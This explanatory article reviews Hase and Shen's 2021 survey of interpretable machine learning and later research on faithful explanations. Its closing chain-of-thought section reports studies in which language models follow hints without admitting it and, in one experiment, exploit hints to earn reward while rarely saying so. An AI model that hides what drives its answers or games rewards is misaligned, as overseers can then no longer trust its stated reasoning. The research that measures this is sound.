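# Peter Hase and Owen Shen's 2021 review of interpretable machine learning: its opinions, its 70 paper summaries and what later work found

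## What Hase and Shen published in April 2021

Interpretable machine learning studies how trained models arrive at their outputs and how people can understand them. Training a neural network adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, but a person can learn little from reading those numbers. Researchers have tried leaving the model as it is and adding an explanation method, a procedure that produces an account of why the model gave an output. They have also tried building models simple enough to read directly.

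On 9 April 2021, Peter Hase, a PhD student at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, and Owen Shen of the University of California San Diego published *Opinions on Interpretable Machine Learning and 70 Summaries of Recent Papers* on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. They wrote it because interpretability had become more prominent. In 2016 it was one bullet point in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely read research agenda. By 2020 it filled whole sections of such agendas, and at that year's ACL, a leading conference on language processing, it drew more video views than any other area. Hase and Shen wanted to know what progress in the field looks like and whether researchers were making any.

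Hase and Shen wrote for people who already knew the basics. They recommended that other readers start with a primer such as *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), in which Lipton complained that many papers call a model interpretable without defining the word. A year earlier, as an undergraduate, Shen had used Lipton's scheme to organize *Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of the field published in The Gradient. Shen ended that survey unsure whether existing explanations helped anyone in practice, and thought they might do harm, while every method took extra computing time, reduced accuracy, or both.

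### The basic terms

Suppose a bank uses a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or refuse loans. Its input is a table row listing the applicant's income, debt, age, postcode and so on. Feature importance is a set of scores for how much each entry contributed to the decision. For a photograph, the same kind of scores can be drawn over the image to make a saliency map. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the decision, such as $1,000 less debt. If the applicant can make that change, the explanation offers recourse.

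Between the row and the verdict, a neural network computes layers of internal numbers, called activations, which make up its representation of the applicant. A language model handling the application may also write out its reasoning before its answer, which is called a chain of thought. A common way to test any of these accounts is to change the input and see how the output changes. But a row with the income deleted is an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the model's training data, so the model's response to it may reveal little about how it treats ordinary applicants.

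The most important distinction in the post is between faithfulness and plausibility. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) defined faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing people find the explanation. For example, if a classifier refused someone a loan because of their postcode but the explanation cited heavy debt, a loan officer would find the explanation convincing even though it was unfaithful.

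Simulatability is how well an observer can predict the model's outputs. Researchers usually measure it by showing one group of people some past decisions with explanations and another group the same decisions without them, then asking both to predict new ones. (In Lipton's older usage, which Shen's survey follows, the word means that a person could walk through the model's steps.)

A useful explanation can still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words whenever a text model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, though the highlights carry no information about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore wanted to keep human judgment out of tests of faithfulness. They also showed that existing tests rely heavily on assumptions. A common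 one is that two models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way, but two banks can refuse the same applicants for different reasons. They expected no method to be perfectly faithful and asked for a graded measure for judging when a method is faithful enough to use. The field still lacks an agreed measure. According to a November 2026 thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, researchers rely on stand-in measures that give different conclusions across tasks and models, and validating them remains an open problem.

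### Contents and selection

Hase and Shen first give their opinions, area by area, and then the summaries. Each summary runs from a paragraph to about a page. It usually covers the set-up and the main numbers, and sometimes includes a criticism. In each of 13 areas, they marked one paper as the highlight for readers with less time. The post ends with a list of further papers without summaries.

| Area | Summaries | Subject |
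|---|---|---|
| Theory and opinion | 5 | What an explanation is and what it is for |
| Evaluation | 9 | Tests of whether explanations are accurate or useful |
| Feature importance | 10 | Scores for the parts of an input |
| Representations and weights | 5 | The meaning of a network's internal numbers |
| Counterfactuals and recourse | 4 | Changes to an input that would change the output |
| Examples and prototypes | 4 | Explaining one case by similar cases |
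| Influential training data | 2 | The training examples behind an output |
| Natural language explanations | 8 | Explanations in words |
| More easily interpreted models | 6 | Models that people can read |
| Robust and adversarial explanations | 6 | Explanations under manipulation or changed data |
| Unit testing | 1 | Small checks of a model's behavior |
| Reinforcement learning agents | 8 | Systems that learn to act by trial and error |
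| Interpretability in practice | 2 | Use by companies and researchers |

These counts are a poor guide to the size of each area. Hase and Shen said their selection was non-random and limited to roughly the previous three years, and they called their division into areas very ad hoc. They included eight summaries on agents, although they had found surprisingly little work on them. They also warned that the post reflects the interests of two people and includes a few of their own papers. One of those is *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), which Hase wrote with Mohit Bansal, who also gave feedback on the post. Someone else wrote its summary, which, like eight others, comes from the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of alignment research. Hase and Shen promised a list of another 90 papers, but the counts in the list's headings add up to 83.

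### The general verdict

Hase and Shen thought the theory had made good progress. Borrowing from psychology, linguistics and philosophy, researchers had given the field clearer concepts, simulatability and faithfulness among them. Methods had improved too, and Hase and Shen listed five things that researchers could now do in at least some cases:

- identify the concept that a particular neuron represents
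- find a small part of the input that accounts for most of the output
- find changes to an input that produce a requested prediction
- trace an individual prediction to the training data that influenced it
- generate explanations in words that are somewhat informative about the model's reasoning

Hase and Shen complained that these results did not form a coherent body of work. Many researchers proposing new methods restated the goals of explanation from scratch or used the new vocabulary only loosely. The field had many evaluation procedures but no shared view of which question each one answered, so the choice among them looked almost arbitrary. In work on feature importance, researchers rarely said whether they meant to explain one trained model, a family of models or the task itself. It was also hard to find a direct comparison of how well methods answered a given question that covered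 more than a couple of papers.

Part of the cause was that three research communities, one around the general machine learning conferences, one in language processing and one in computer vision, rarely cited each other even when their methods were extremely similar. Another part was money and effort. The inventor of a method for finding a model's errors ought to compare it with every other way of finding errors, but that takes expensive studies with expert users, and an automatic test against similar methods is much easier to run. These were Hase and Shen's impressions from wide reading, and they gave no citation counts. Their 70 summaries support the impressions at least on evaluation, where the tests range from measuring reaction times to researchers' own inspection of pictures.

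### Recourse, prototypes and training data

Hase and Shen considered recourse particularly important for two reasons. People whom a model treats badly deserve a way to change the result, and working out what would have changed an output is central to any causal understanding of the model. The paper they highlighted describes a method called DiCE, tested on lending and credit data among others. DiCE searches for several altered versions of an application at once, favoring those that win approval, stay close to the original and differ from one another. It then undoes unnecessary changes and discards impossible ones, such as more education without more years of age. To test how much such a set conveys about the model, its developers had a very simple program, standing in for a person, classify nearby cases using only the original and four alternatives. The program's F1 score, which accounts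 for both missed cases and false alarms, was 44 out of 100, so the alternatives gave only a rough picture of the model, though they could still be useful advice for an applicant. Evidence from people was also thin. In a study where graduate students learned to tell bird species apart, those who saw counterfactual images scored highest, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, had raised the more basic objection that the smallest change needed to reverse a loan refusal may differ from person to person. Paying off $1,000 is easy for one applicant and unaffordable for another, and the bank's data may not distinguish between them. DiCE partly addresses this by generating varied alternatives for the applicant to choose from.

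Hase and Shen were lukewarm about explaining by example. The approach seemed worth having alongside others because people like to reason by analogy, but they wanted more systematic evaluation, and their own summaries show why. The model they highlighted, from *This Looks Like That* (2019), classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with ten stored prototypes for each species, such as a red belly or a particular foot, and loses at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. The claim that this helps people understand the model rests on well-chosen pictures, and in two of the other three papers the authors also relied mainly on looking at examples.

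Hase and Shen expected methods for finding influential training data to become more valuable as datasets grew and screening stayed imperfect. The basic tool, the influence function, estimates how a model would change if one training example counted for more or less, without retraining the model. In the 2017 paper they highlighted, the estimates matched actual retraining well on images of handwritten digits. A 2020 method was better than earlier ones at finding mislabeled data. To test it, researchers mislabeled 10% of an image dataset and ranked every example by its influence on the model's error on that same example. The first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the bad labels, compared with less than half for the older methods. Explaining an individual decision, such as why an applicant was refused, is harder than catching wrong labels, and for that task the 2020 paper gave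 only examples that looked reasonable. Hase and Shen hoped to pair such tools with quick repairs that would undo the effect of bad data.

### Models that people can read directly

Hase and Shen were most guarded about models that need no separate explanation. They called the area promising but were not convinced that it would influence how developers build the highest-performing systems. They noted that networks trained on huge amounts of images and text seemed to learn many clear human concepts anyway, and asked whether training on such data guarantees this. They also thought that the area's strong skeptics of explaining deep learning were fair about the literature's shortcomings but unfair about its recent progress.

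Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best known of those skeptics. She argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would be identical to the model and could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten. An explanation can also match the model's outputs while relying on different features. For example, if a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, its predictions will correlate with race, so an explanation based on race could fit them well even though the model never uses race.

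Her second claim is that choosing an interpretable model usually sacrifices no accuracy, at least where the data are tables with meaningful columns. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. The program CORELS produced a list of three rules based on age, sex and number of past offenses that was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The length of the COMPAS questionnaire also makes errors likely, since if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake. Rudin proposed that for certain high-stakes decisions the law should forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs as well.

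Shen's survey includes a small experiment that shows a limit of this argument. Shen trained decision trees of the same depth to recognize handwritten digits. A tree given five readable features, such as the width of the image and its number of corners, got 33% right on its training data, and a tree given raw pixels got 50%. Unlike an image, a loan application already has meaningful columns. Both judgments can be true, because Rudin was writing about courts, hospitals and lenders, and Hase and Shen were writing about the most capable systems.

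Jacovi and Goldberg called inherent interpretability a claim that its proponents must verify like any other, and one of the papers in the post supports this view. It examines networks assembled from modules with names like "find" and "filter", and confirms that after ordinary training some modules do jobs other than the ones their names suggest. Extra supervision of the modules helped a good deal, while several of the other remedies reduced accuracy.

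Later evidence has strengthened each side's case for the kinds of problem it emphasizes. INFORMS (2026), a professional society for analytics, reported in April on a talk in which Rudin described a public competition to predict loan defaults from credit data. The organizers had told entrants to build black boxes and then explain them, assuming that interpretable models could not be as accurate, which proved false. In an interview with AIhub, however, Rudin accepted black boxes where mistakes matter little or a person can correct them, and said that nobody yet knows how to make large language models interpretable.

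*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey from January 2026, reports that models designed for interpretability typically do worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that most such designs had been tested only at small or moderate scale. The largest effort among these sources is Steerling, a language model with 8 billion parameters, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). Its developers fitted trends to smaller models and used them to predict Steerling's error to within 0.11 nats, their unit of error. So interpretable language models can improve predictably with computing power, which was far from obvious in 2021. Steerling does not yet remove Hase and Shen's doubt, which was about the very strongest systems.

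### Reception

The post received a score of 142 on the forum. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who ran the Alignment Newsletter, called it great and compared it to three months of newsletters devoted only to interpretability. He suggested the 13 highlights for readers who found 70 summaries too many. His account in the newsletter was slightly more positive than the original, saying that conceptual clarity had improved dramatically where Hase and Shen had written of good progress in theory.

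Shah had first posted a draft in the comments, with the five kinds of progress copied from the post. Shen replied that one more subfield had seen a lot of progress, the creation of "somewhat competitive models that are inherently more interpretable", and Shah added it as a sixth. The addition is odd given the doubts Hase and Shen express about that area in the post, though a model can be somewhat competitive without ever influencing the best systems. Shah suggested that Hase and Shen update their list, which still has five entries. Other readers mostly offered thanks, and one was turning the summaries into flashcards. Another asked whether Hase and Shen could add authors' names to the entries, which give each paper's title, year and usually its venue.

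## Explanations that point to input features, 2016 to 2026

By 2021 researchers had published dozens of methods for scoring the parts of an input. LIME, from 2016, makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, fits a weighted sum to the results and uses the weights as scores. SHAP, from 2017, divides the output among the features using a game theory rule for sharing a payout among players. Integrated gradients, also from 2017, moves in small steps from a blank input to the real one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way.

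Suppose one of these methods ranks postcode as the most important entry in a refused loan application. Hase and Shen pointed out that such a ranking could describe three different things. The first is the bank's current model. The second is the models that the bank's training procedure tends to produce, since a second run from a different random start might yield a model that relies more on income. The third is the task, meaning whether anyone could predict repayment well without postcodes. A test that suits one of these can mislead about another. For example, if the bank deletes all postcodes, trains a new model and finds it just as accurate, this shows that the task does not require postcodes, but the old model may still have refused the applicant because of their postcode.

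*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2018 paper that Hase and Shen summarize, tests whether saliency maps depend on the trained model. The researchers replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, a few layers at a time, which destroys what the classifiers have learned. Maps based on plain gradients changed, as they should, but maps from a method called Guided Backprop did not, so the Guided Backprop maps could hardly have been describing what the classifiers had learned.

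### Can people predict the model better?

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used two tests of whether explanations improve simulatability, meaning how well people can predict a model's outputs. In the forward test, participants studied 16 inputs with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated their predictions for the same new inputs. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input with the model's output and predicted the model's output for an edited version of the input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The model was wrong on half the inputs, so participants could not succeed just by knowing the right answer.

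Hase and Bansal compared LIME with four other methods: Anchor, which gives an if-then rule; a series of edits to the input that ends by reversing the output; prototypes, which are similar past cases; and a combination of LIME and the other three. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They made 2,166 predictions about two kinds of classifier. One kind classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table row to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

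Without explanations, participants were right about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on tables. LIME raised accuracy on tables by 11 points, and prototypes raised it by 9.5 points in the counterfactual test. These were the only statistically significant gains in 20 comparisons. Even they may be due to chance, because about one comparison in 20 comes out significant by luck at the usual threshold and the researchers did not correct for this. The margins of error were also wide, around 8 to 13 points, so the study may have missed real benefits from the other methods. Participants' ratings of how well each explanation showed the model's reasons did not predict whether they would answer correctly, though the data could not rule out a modest link.

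In one of the failures, the classifier had labeled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. Participants had to predict its label after "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid". The label changed to negative, and only seven of 13 answers were right. LIME had listed all three words but given each a tiny weight. Anchor's rule required the word "bittersweet", so it did not apply to the new sentence.

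Anchor had looked much better in its inventors' own study. Hase and Shen report that the share of correct predictions rose from 50–60% to more than 90%, but participants could decline to answer, and those who saw Anchor's rules answered fewer questions. Hase and Bansal required participants to answer every question. In another study covered in the review, people tried to predict the outputs of a model that answers questions about pictures. Explanations such as heat maps didn't help significantly, but showing people the model's answer after each guess raised their accuracy by 30 points.

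Explanations might still improve decisions without making the model more predictable. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) describes a trial in which 1,058 people guessed ages from photographs of faces. Hase and Shen chose it as their highlighted paper on evaluation.

| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Photograph and model's guess | 8.4 |
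| The same, with the model's real saliency map | 8.0 |
| The same, with a map from a model trained on misleading backgrounds | 8.5 |
| The same, with a random map | 8.7 |

The model's guess helped, but none of the maps made a significant further difference. The trial was large enough to have a 93% chance of detecting a one-year effect. Participants rated the real maps 5.4 out of 7 for being clear and reasonable, and gave even the random maps, which highlighted spots around the edge of the photograph, 4.7. Giving the model a name, Pat, and a picture reduced the error as much as the real maps did. Chu and colleagues gave participants only a short guide to reading the maps, and said that longer training might change the result.

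If a model is simple enough, people can see its actual weights instead of an estimate of them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied the effect of showing the weights in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features, and participants saw either the weights or only the outputs. The model was easiest to predict when it had two features and visible weights, and hardest when it had eight features and visible weights. Hase and Shen missed the second result and reported that visible weights helped in general.

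In the first two experiments, seeing the model's weights also made people worse at catching its mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. When they used the screen to draw attention to the apartment's odd layout, the difference essentially disappeared. The participants were laypeople, and a professional valuer might cope better with eight weights.

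### Tests by removal

Researchers more often test feature importance automatically, by removing features. Two common measures come from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for text classifiers, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists them among the ways to measure faithfulness. Both start from the model's confidence in its original output:

- comprehensiveness = confidence on the whole input − confidence without the highlighted words
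- sufficiency = confidence on the whole input − confidence on the highlighted words alone

Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that "The plot drags but the acting is superb" is a positive review, and an explanation highlights "superb". Confidence falls to 35% when that word is removed, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. Confidence is 85% when the classifier sees only that word, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Higher comprehensiveness is better, but lower sufficiency is better, despite its name, so "superb" does well on both. If the explanation had highlighted "plot" instead, removing it might have left confidence at 89%, for a comprehensiveness of only 0.01.

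But the review without "superb" is an out-of-distribution input, so confidence may have fallen because "superb" mattered or because the classifier behaves erratically on broken sentences. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be. Their image classifier was right on 76.68% of ordinary photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a uniform color, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained a new classifier on photographs altered in the same way, and it reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had therefore survived, and the first classifier failed mainly because the pictures were unfamiliar.

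Hooker and colleagues' remedy was a test called remove and retrain, or ROAR. Researchers delete the pixels that a method ranks highest in every training and test image, train new classifiers from scratch and measure how far accuracy falls. A better method should cause a bigger fall. Most of the methods they tested did no better than random deletion. The exceptions were two techniques that combine many noisy estimates, and the researchers could not explain why these did better.

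But ROAR tests a new model, not the one people wanted to explain. Hooker and colleagues conceded this but replied that when accuracy falls, the deleted pixels were very likely useful to the original model too. If accuracy holds up, the new model may have found the same information in other pixels. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR is more a measure of which features matter in the dataset, and another 2020 paper in the post called the procedure data interpretation rather than model interpretation. ROAR is therefore better suited to questions about the task, or about a family of models, than to explaining why the bank's current model refused someone.

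Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a more damaging problem. Blurring saliency maps before the test improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring cannot add information about the model. The improvement seems to come from the shape of the deleted area. On photographs of birds, accuracy after retraining was 71% when they deleted half the pixels at random, and 28% when they deleted a random rectangle covering half the picture. Neither deletion uses any knowledge of the model, so a method can do well in ROAR just by highlighting large blobs.

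Two months after the post, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, proposed a remedy for people who want to explain one particular model. They thought Hooker and colleagues had misdescribed the problem. When someone replaces a feature and a single trained model's confidence falls, the replacement clearly caused the fall. The problem is that the size of the fall depends on things people do not expect an explanation to reflect.

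Hase and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. To score a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a blank symbol and subtracts the model's confidence on the blank from its confidence on the word. The blank never appeared in training, so the model's response to it depends largely on the model's random starting weights and its designers' settings. Two classifiers that had learned the same things about every word could therefore produce different scores. Hase and colleagues called such explanations socially misaligned, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

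Their solution was to include incomplete inputs in the training data. For every training example, they added a copy with the same label and 50% to 95% of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but raised it by as much as 22.9 points on inputs with missing words. How the researchers filled the gaps no longer made much difference.

Explanations often scored worse on these models, with comprehensiveness up to 24 points lower on a scale of 100. Hase and colleagues took this as evidence that unfamiliar inputs had been distorting the scores of ordinary models. Random search, which tries random highlights and keeps the best, gave better sufficiency than LIME in nine of ten comparisons with the same computing budget. Only a new search method that Hase and colleagues developed beat random search consistently. Both searches optimize the test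 score directly, so their advantage is meaningful only to the extent that the score is.

Unlike ROAR, this remedy tests the same model that it explains. But it requires control over training, so an auditor who receives a finished model cannot use it. A bank that retrains its model this way can explain the new model's decisions, but not the refusals its old model made last year.

For models that are already trained, the choice of what to replace removed features with is still a serious problem. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 methods by how quickly an image classifier's output fell as the pixels each method rated most important were replaced. The ranking depended heavily on whether the replacement was a fixed value, noise or a local average. They proved that this happens even when the model is a weighted sum. Setting a feature to zero changes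 the output by the feature's weight times its value, so methods that multiply the two rank highest. Adding random noise changes the output, on average, in proportion to the weight alone, so different methods rank highest.

The reverse test starts from a blank image and adds the top-ranked pixels first. It gave steadier rankings, but 80% of its score came from highly unfamiliar images. Picard and colleagues tried existing replacements, but none of them both removed information and kept images familiar. They had more success with an artificial image that they computed separately for each model.

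Hase remarked in 2024 that saliency methods had fallen out of favor, but researchers still develop and test them. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (October 2026) measures faithfulness with the same kind of removal test, which it calls common practice, but tries two kinds of replacement as a precaution. For current language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that removal tests can be unfair because some methods' scores lead to the loss of more information than others, and it adjusts for the expected loss.

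### Explanations that mislead

A removal test at least checks an explanation against the model, and most people who receive an explanation cannot do that. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked law students what a model that advises on bail should consider. The students rejected race and gender, and most wanted it to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored jail terms and missed court dates.

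Of the students who saw the model's real rules, 9.1% would have deployed it, compared with 88% of those who saw an explanation that omitted race and gender and cited the two approved facts. An explanation that omitted all four facts persuaded 70%, and one that included all four persuaded 10%. Every explanation agreed with the model on at least 97% of cases, so high agreement did not stop an explanation from misleading people. Only 41 students took part, about ten per group, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. In a follow-up, six other students could explore several explanations of the model, and only one trusted the model. Hase and Shen also report a 2020 paper's finding that developers can make biased models for which LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations.

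An explanation can also become wrong without any intent to deceive. A simple model that imitates the bank's classifier well on this year's applicants may imitate it badly after a recession. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) presents a method for choosing the simple model with the smallest error under the worst of a set of possible data shifts, instead of the smallest average error on existing data. Hase and Shen counted the paper among the area's exceptional contributions. They reported that when the data shifted, explanations built from LIME became 14 to 19 points less accurate at predicting the model's outputs, while the comparable robust explanations lost at most 3.3 points.

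### Should similar inputs get similar explanations?

Hase and Shen were much less sympathetic to the demand, made in some papers, that explanations stay the same under tiny changes to the input. They argued that if tiny changes influence the model, an explanation should describe this influence, not hide it. They suspected that the demand put plausibility ahead of faithfulness.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, had made the case for stability. They argued that an explanation of one input should hold for its close neighbors, especially if people want to use it to predict the model's behavior there. To measure instability, they searched the neighborhood of an input x for the input x′ that maximizes

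‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where e(x) is the list of importance scores for x. A large value means that a small step in the input produces a big change in the explanation. In one example, a classifier gave a photograph of a dog and an almost indistinguishable copy the same label, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the two saliency maps were strikingly different.

Hase and Shen are plainly right about some models. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that sends inputs with the values 2.99 and 3.01 down different branches. The branches may use entirely different features, in which case faithful explanations of the two inputs have to differ. The dog example is also less damning than it looks, because its maps were plain gradients. These measure exactly how the output responds to each pixel, so the difference between the maps was a real property of the classifier.

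LIME relies on random samples, so its scores can vary between two runs on the same input even though the model hasn't changed. Variation that comes from a method's own sampling is error, so faithfulness to the model can't justify it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that methods that alter inputs are less stable than those based on gradients. In a second paper from the same year, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), they reported that most methods are unstable even when the model is stable.

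*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) proposes judging an explanation's stability across inputs that produce similar outputs, rather than inputs that look alike. Tests would then no longer count an explanation as unstable just because the model's output jumped between similar-looking inputs. This would not help with the decision tree, whose two branches can reach the same output for different reasons.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had anticipated much of the objection. They thought that someone debugging a model probably needs to see its erratic influences, while someone trying to understand the phenomenon behind the data needs the features the model uses consistently. Debugging concerns the trained model, but understanding the phenomenon partly concerns the task, so the dispute over stability is partly another case of the confusion Hase and Shen had complained about.

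## Explanations in words, 2018 to 2026

A saliency map can show that a postcode counted towards a loan refusal, but not how the model used it. Hase and Shen called explanation in natural language "a critical subarea for AI Safety". They expected words to complement or even replace pictures of a model's reasoning, because language is flexible and lets people ask follow-up questions. But they also thought the area had basic unsolved problems, such as how to train a model to report its internal reasoning truthfully on even a single kind of task.

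The paper they highlighted avoids this problem. It describes a robot that cooks with a person in a computer game. The robot estimates the person's plan, and when that plan differs too much from its own, it sends a message stating both in ready-made sentences. People finished their first task in about 75 seconds with these messages and 150 seconds without them, though the difference disappeared in the second round. The messages could report the robot's plan accurately because it was already written down in a readable form, which a neural network doesn't have.

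### Learning to explain from people

Most of the other researchers collected explanations from people and trained a model to imitate them. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) did this for SNLI, a set of 570,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, a model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. More than 6,000 online workers saw the pairs with their correct labels, highlighted the important words and wrote explanations. One worker explained that "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed" because holding a stick implies using hands.

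Camburu and colleagues trained one model to choose a label and then explain it. When the label was right, they judged 35% of its explanations correct. In another design, the model wrote the explanation first, and a separate network chose the label from the explanation alone. The best version of this design raised the share of correct explanations to 64%, while label accuracy fell from about 84% to 82%. They counted an explanation as correct if it gave the arguments that make the label true, so a correct explanation does not show that the model used those arguments. In the explain-first design, the explanation does determine the label, but nobody can tell why the model wrote that explanation.

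Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, used the same method on a model with 11 billion parameters. They put the word "explain" in front of a film review and trained the model to output "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Raters accepted 90% of the model's explanations on SNLI, compared with 78% of the human ones. On a set of commonsense questions, they accepted 30% of the model's explanations and 16% of the human ones, because many of the human ones were nonsense. Narang and colleagues concluded that the model explained at a human or superhuman level, but conceded that it might "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

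Hase and Shen objected to using human explanations as "gold labels" in this way, because it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. A model that has learned from loan officers to cite heavy debt will score well even when it refused an applicant because of their postcode. The practice may therefore reward deceptive methods. Hase and Shen accepted the comparison only as a way to check whether a model reasons as people do, which requires its explanations to be faithful already. Many papers did not state whether they were testing the explanations or the model's reasoning.

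*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that existing training methods often still fit explanations to outside gold labels. It adds that researchers cannot prepare a set of faithful explanations in advance, because whether an explanation is faithful depends on how the particular model makes its decisions.

### Scoring explanations by prediction

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, scored explanations by whether they help an observer predict the model's output. The difficulty is that an explanation such as "I chose B because B is best" makes prediction easy but conveys nothing about the model's reasons. Their score handles this in four steps:

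1. The observer predicts the model's output from the input alone, and then from the input and the explanation. A case scores 1 if only the second prediction is right, −1 if only the first is right, and 0 otherwise.
2. The observer also tries to predict the output from the explanation alone. If this succeeds, the explanation has leaked the answer.
3. The researchers average the scores separately for leaking cases and for the others.
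4. The final score is the average of those two numbers, however many cases each group contains.

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer and improve the observer's accuracy by 30 points, while the other 20 reduce it by 10 points. The raw gain is (80 × 30 − 20 × 10) / 100 = 22 points, but the adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is (30 − 10) / 2 = 10. Equal weighting is a drawback when one group is tiny. About 97% of the human explanations for SNLI leaked the answer, so half of their score depended on the remaining 3%.

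The observer was itself a language model, which made it possible to score thousands of cases. The table gives the adjusted scores in percentage points.

| Source of the explanations | SNLI | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 14.7 |
| Model that explains every possible answer, then chooses one | 6.7 | 10.3 |
| Model that explains, then answers | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Model trained to answer and explain, with the explanation based on its answer | 4.3 | −1.3 |
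| The same, with the explanation not based on its answer | −15.8 | −7.1 |

The margins of error were as wide as 4.5 points, so the best model scored roughly the same as people. The negative scores in the last row mean that the explanations misled the observer on balance. A standard measure of word overlap with human explanations did not reflect this, and on SNLI all four models scored between 19 and 21 points on it. Human ratings did not track the adjusted score either. The strongest predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave the answer away.

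Hase and colleagues also checked the observer by doing its task themselves on 600 cases. Their scores for individual cases correlated only moderately with the observer's (0.29). When they trained models to produce explanations that would help the observer, the more stable of their two training methods led to a significant improvement in one of four comparisons.

Another way to test explanations is to look for contradictions among them. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) did this in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, using the explain-first model from *e-SNLI*. They wrote an opposite for each of its explanations, for instance by deleting "not". A second network, trained to work back from explanations to inputs, then proposed a new sentence that might lead the model to produce that opposite. Given the statement that a man was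 snowboarding in midair, the model explained one answer with "Snowboarding is done outside" and another with "Snowboarding is not done outside".

Starting from 9,824 test cases, the search found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations, about 443 of them from realistic sentences. Hase and Shen counted such searches among the exceptional contributions to work on robust explanations. Camburu and colleagues pointed out that a contradiction does not prove that either explanation is unfaithful, because the model may have reasoned in opposite ways on the two inputs. That is a serious possibility here because this model chose its labels from its explanations alone.

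### Chain of thought

Large language models have made the explain-first design common, because they can write a chain of thought before answering. Researchers usually use hints to test whether the chain of thought is faithful. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint pointing to a different answer, and keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. The hint very probably caused the switch, so the chain of thought counts as faithful only if it mentions the hint.

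Turpin and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biases to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and models followed the biases without mentioning them. In 2025 Anthropic published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Hase co-wrote. It used six kinds of hint to test models trained to write long chains of thought. The hints included a user's opinion, a visual pattern marking one answer, and an answer hidden in the question's metadata.

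Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space was not the main reason for the omissions. Training that rewarded good outcomes made the models modestly more faithful, but then progress stalled. In another experiment, models learned to exploit hints to earn rewards and mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

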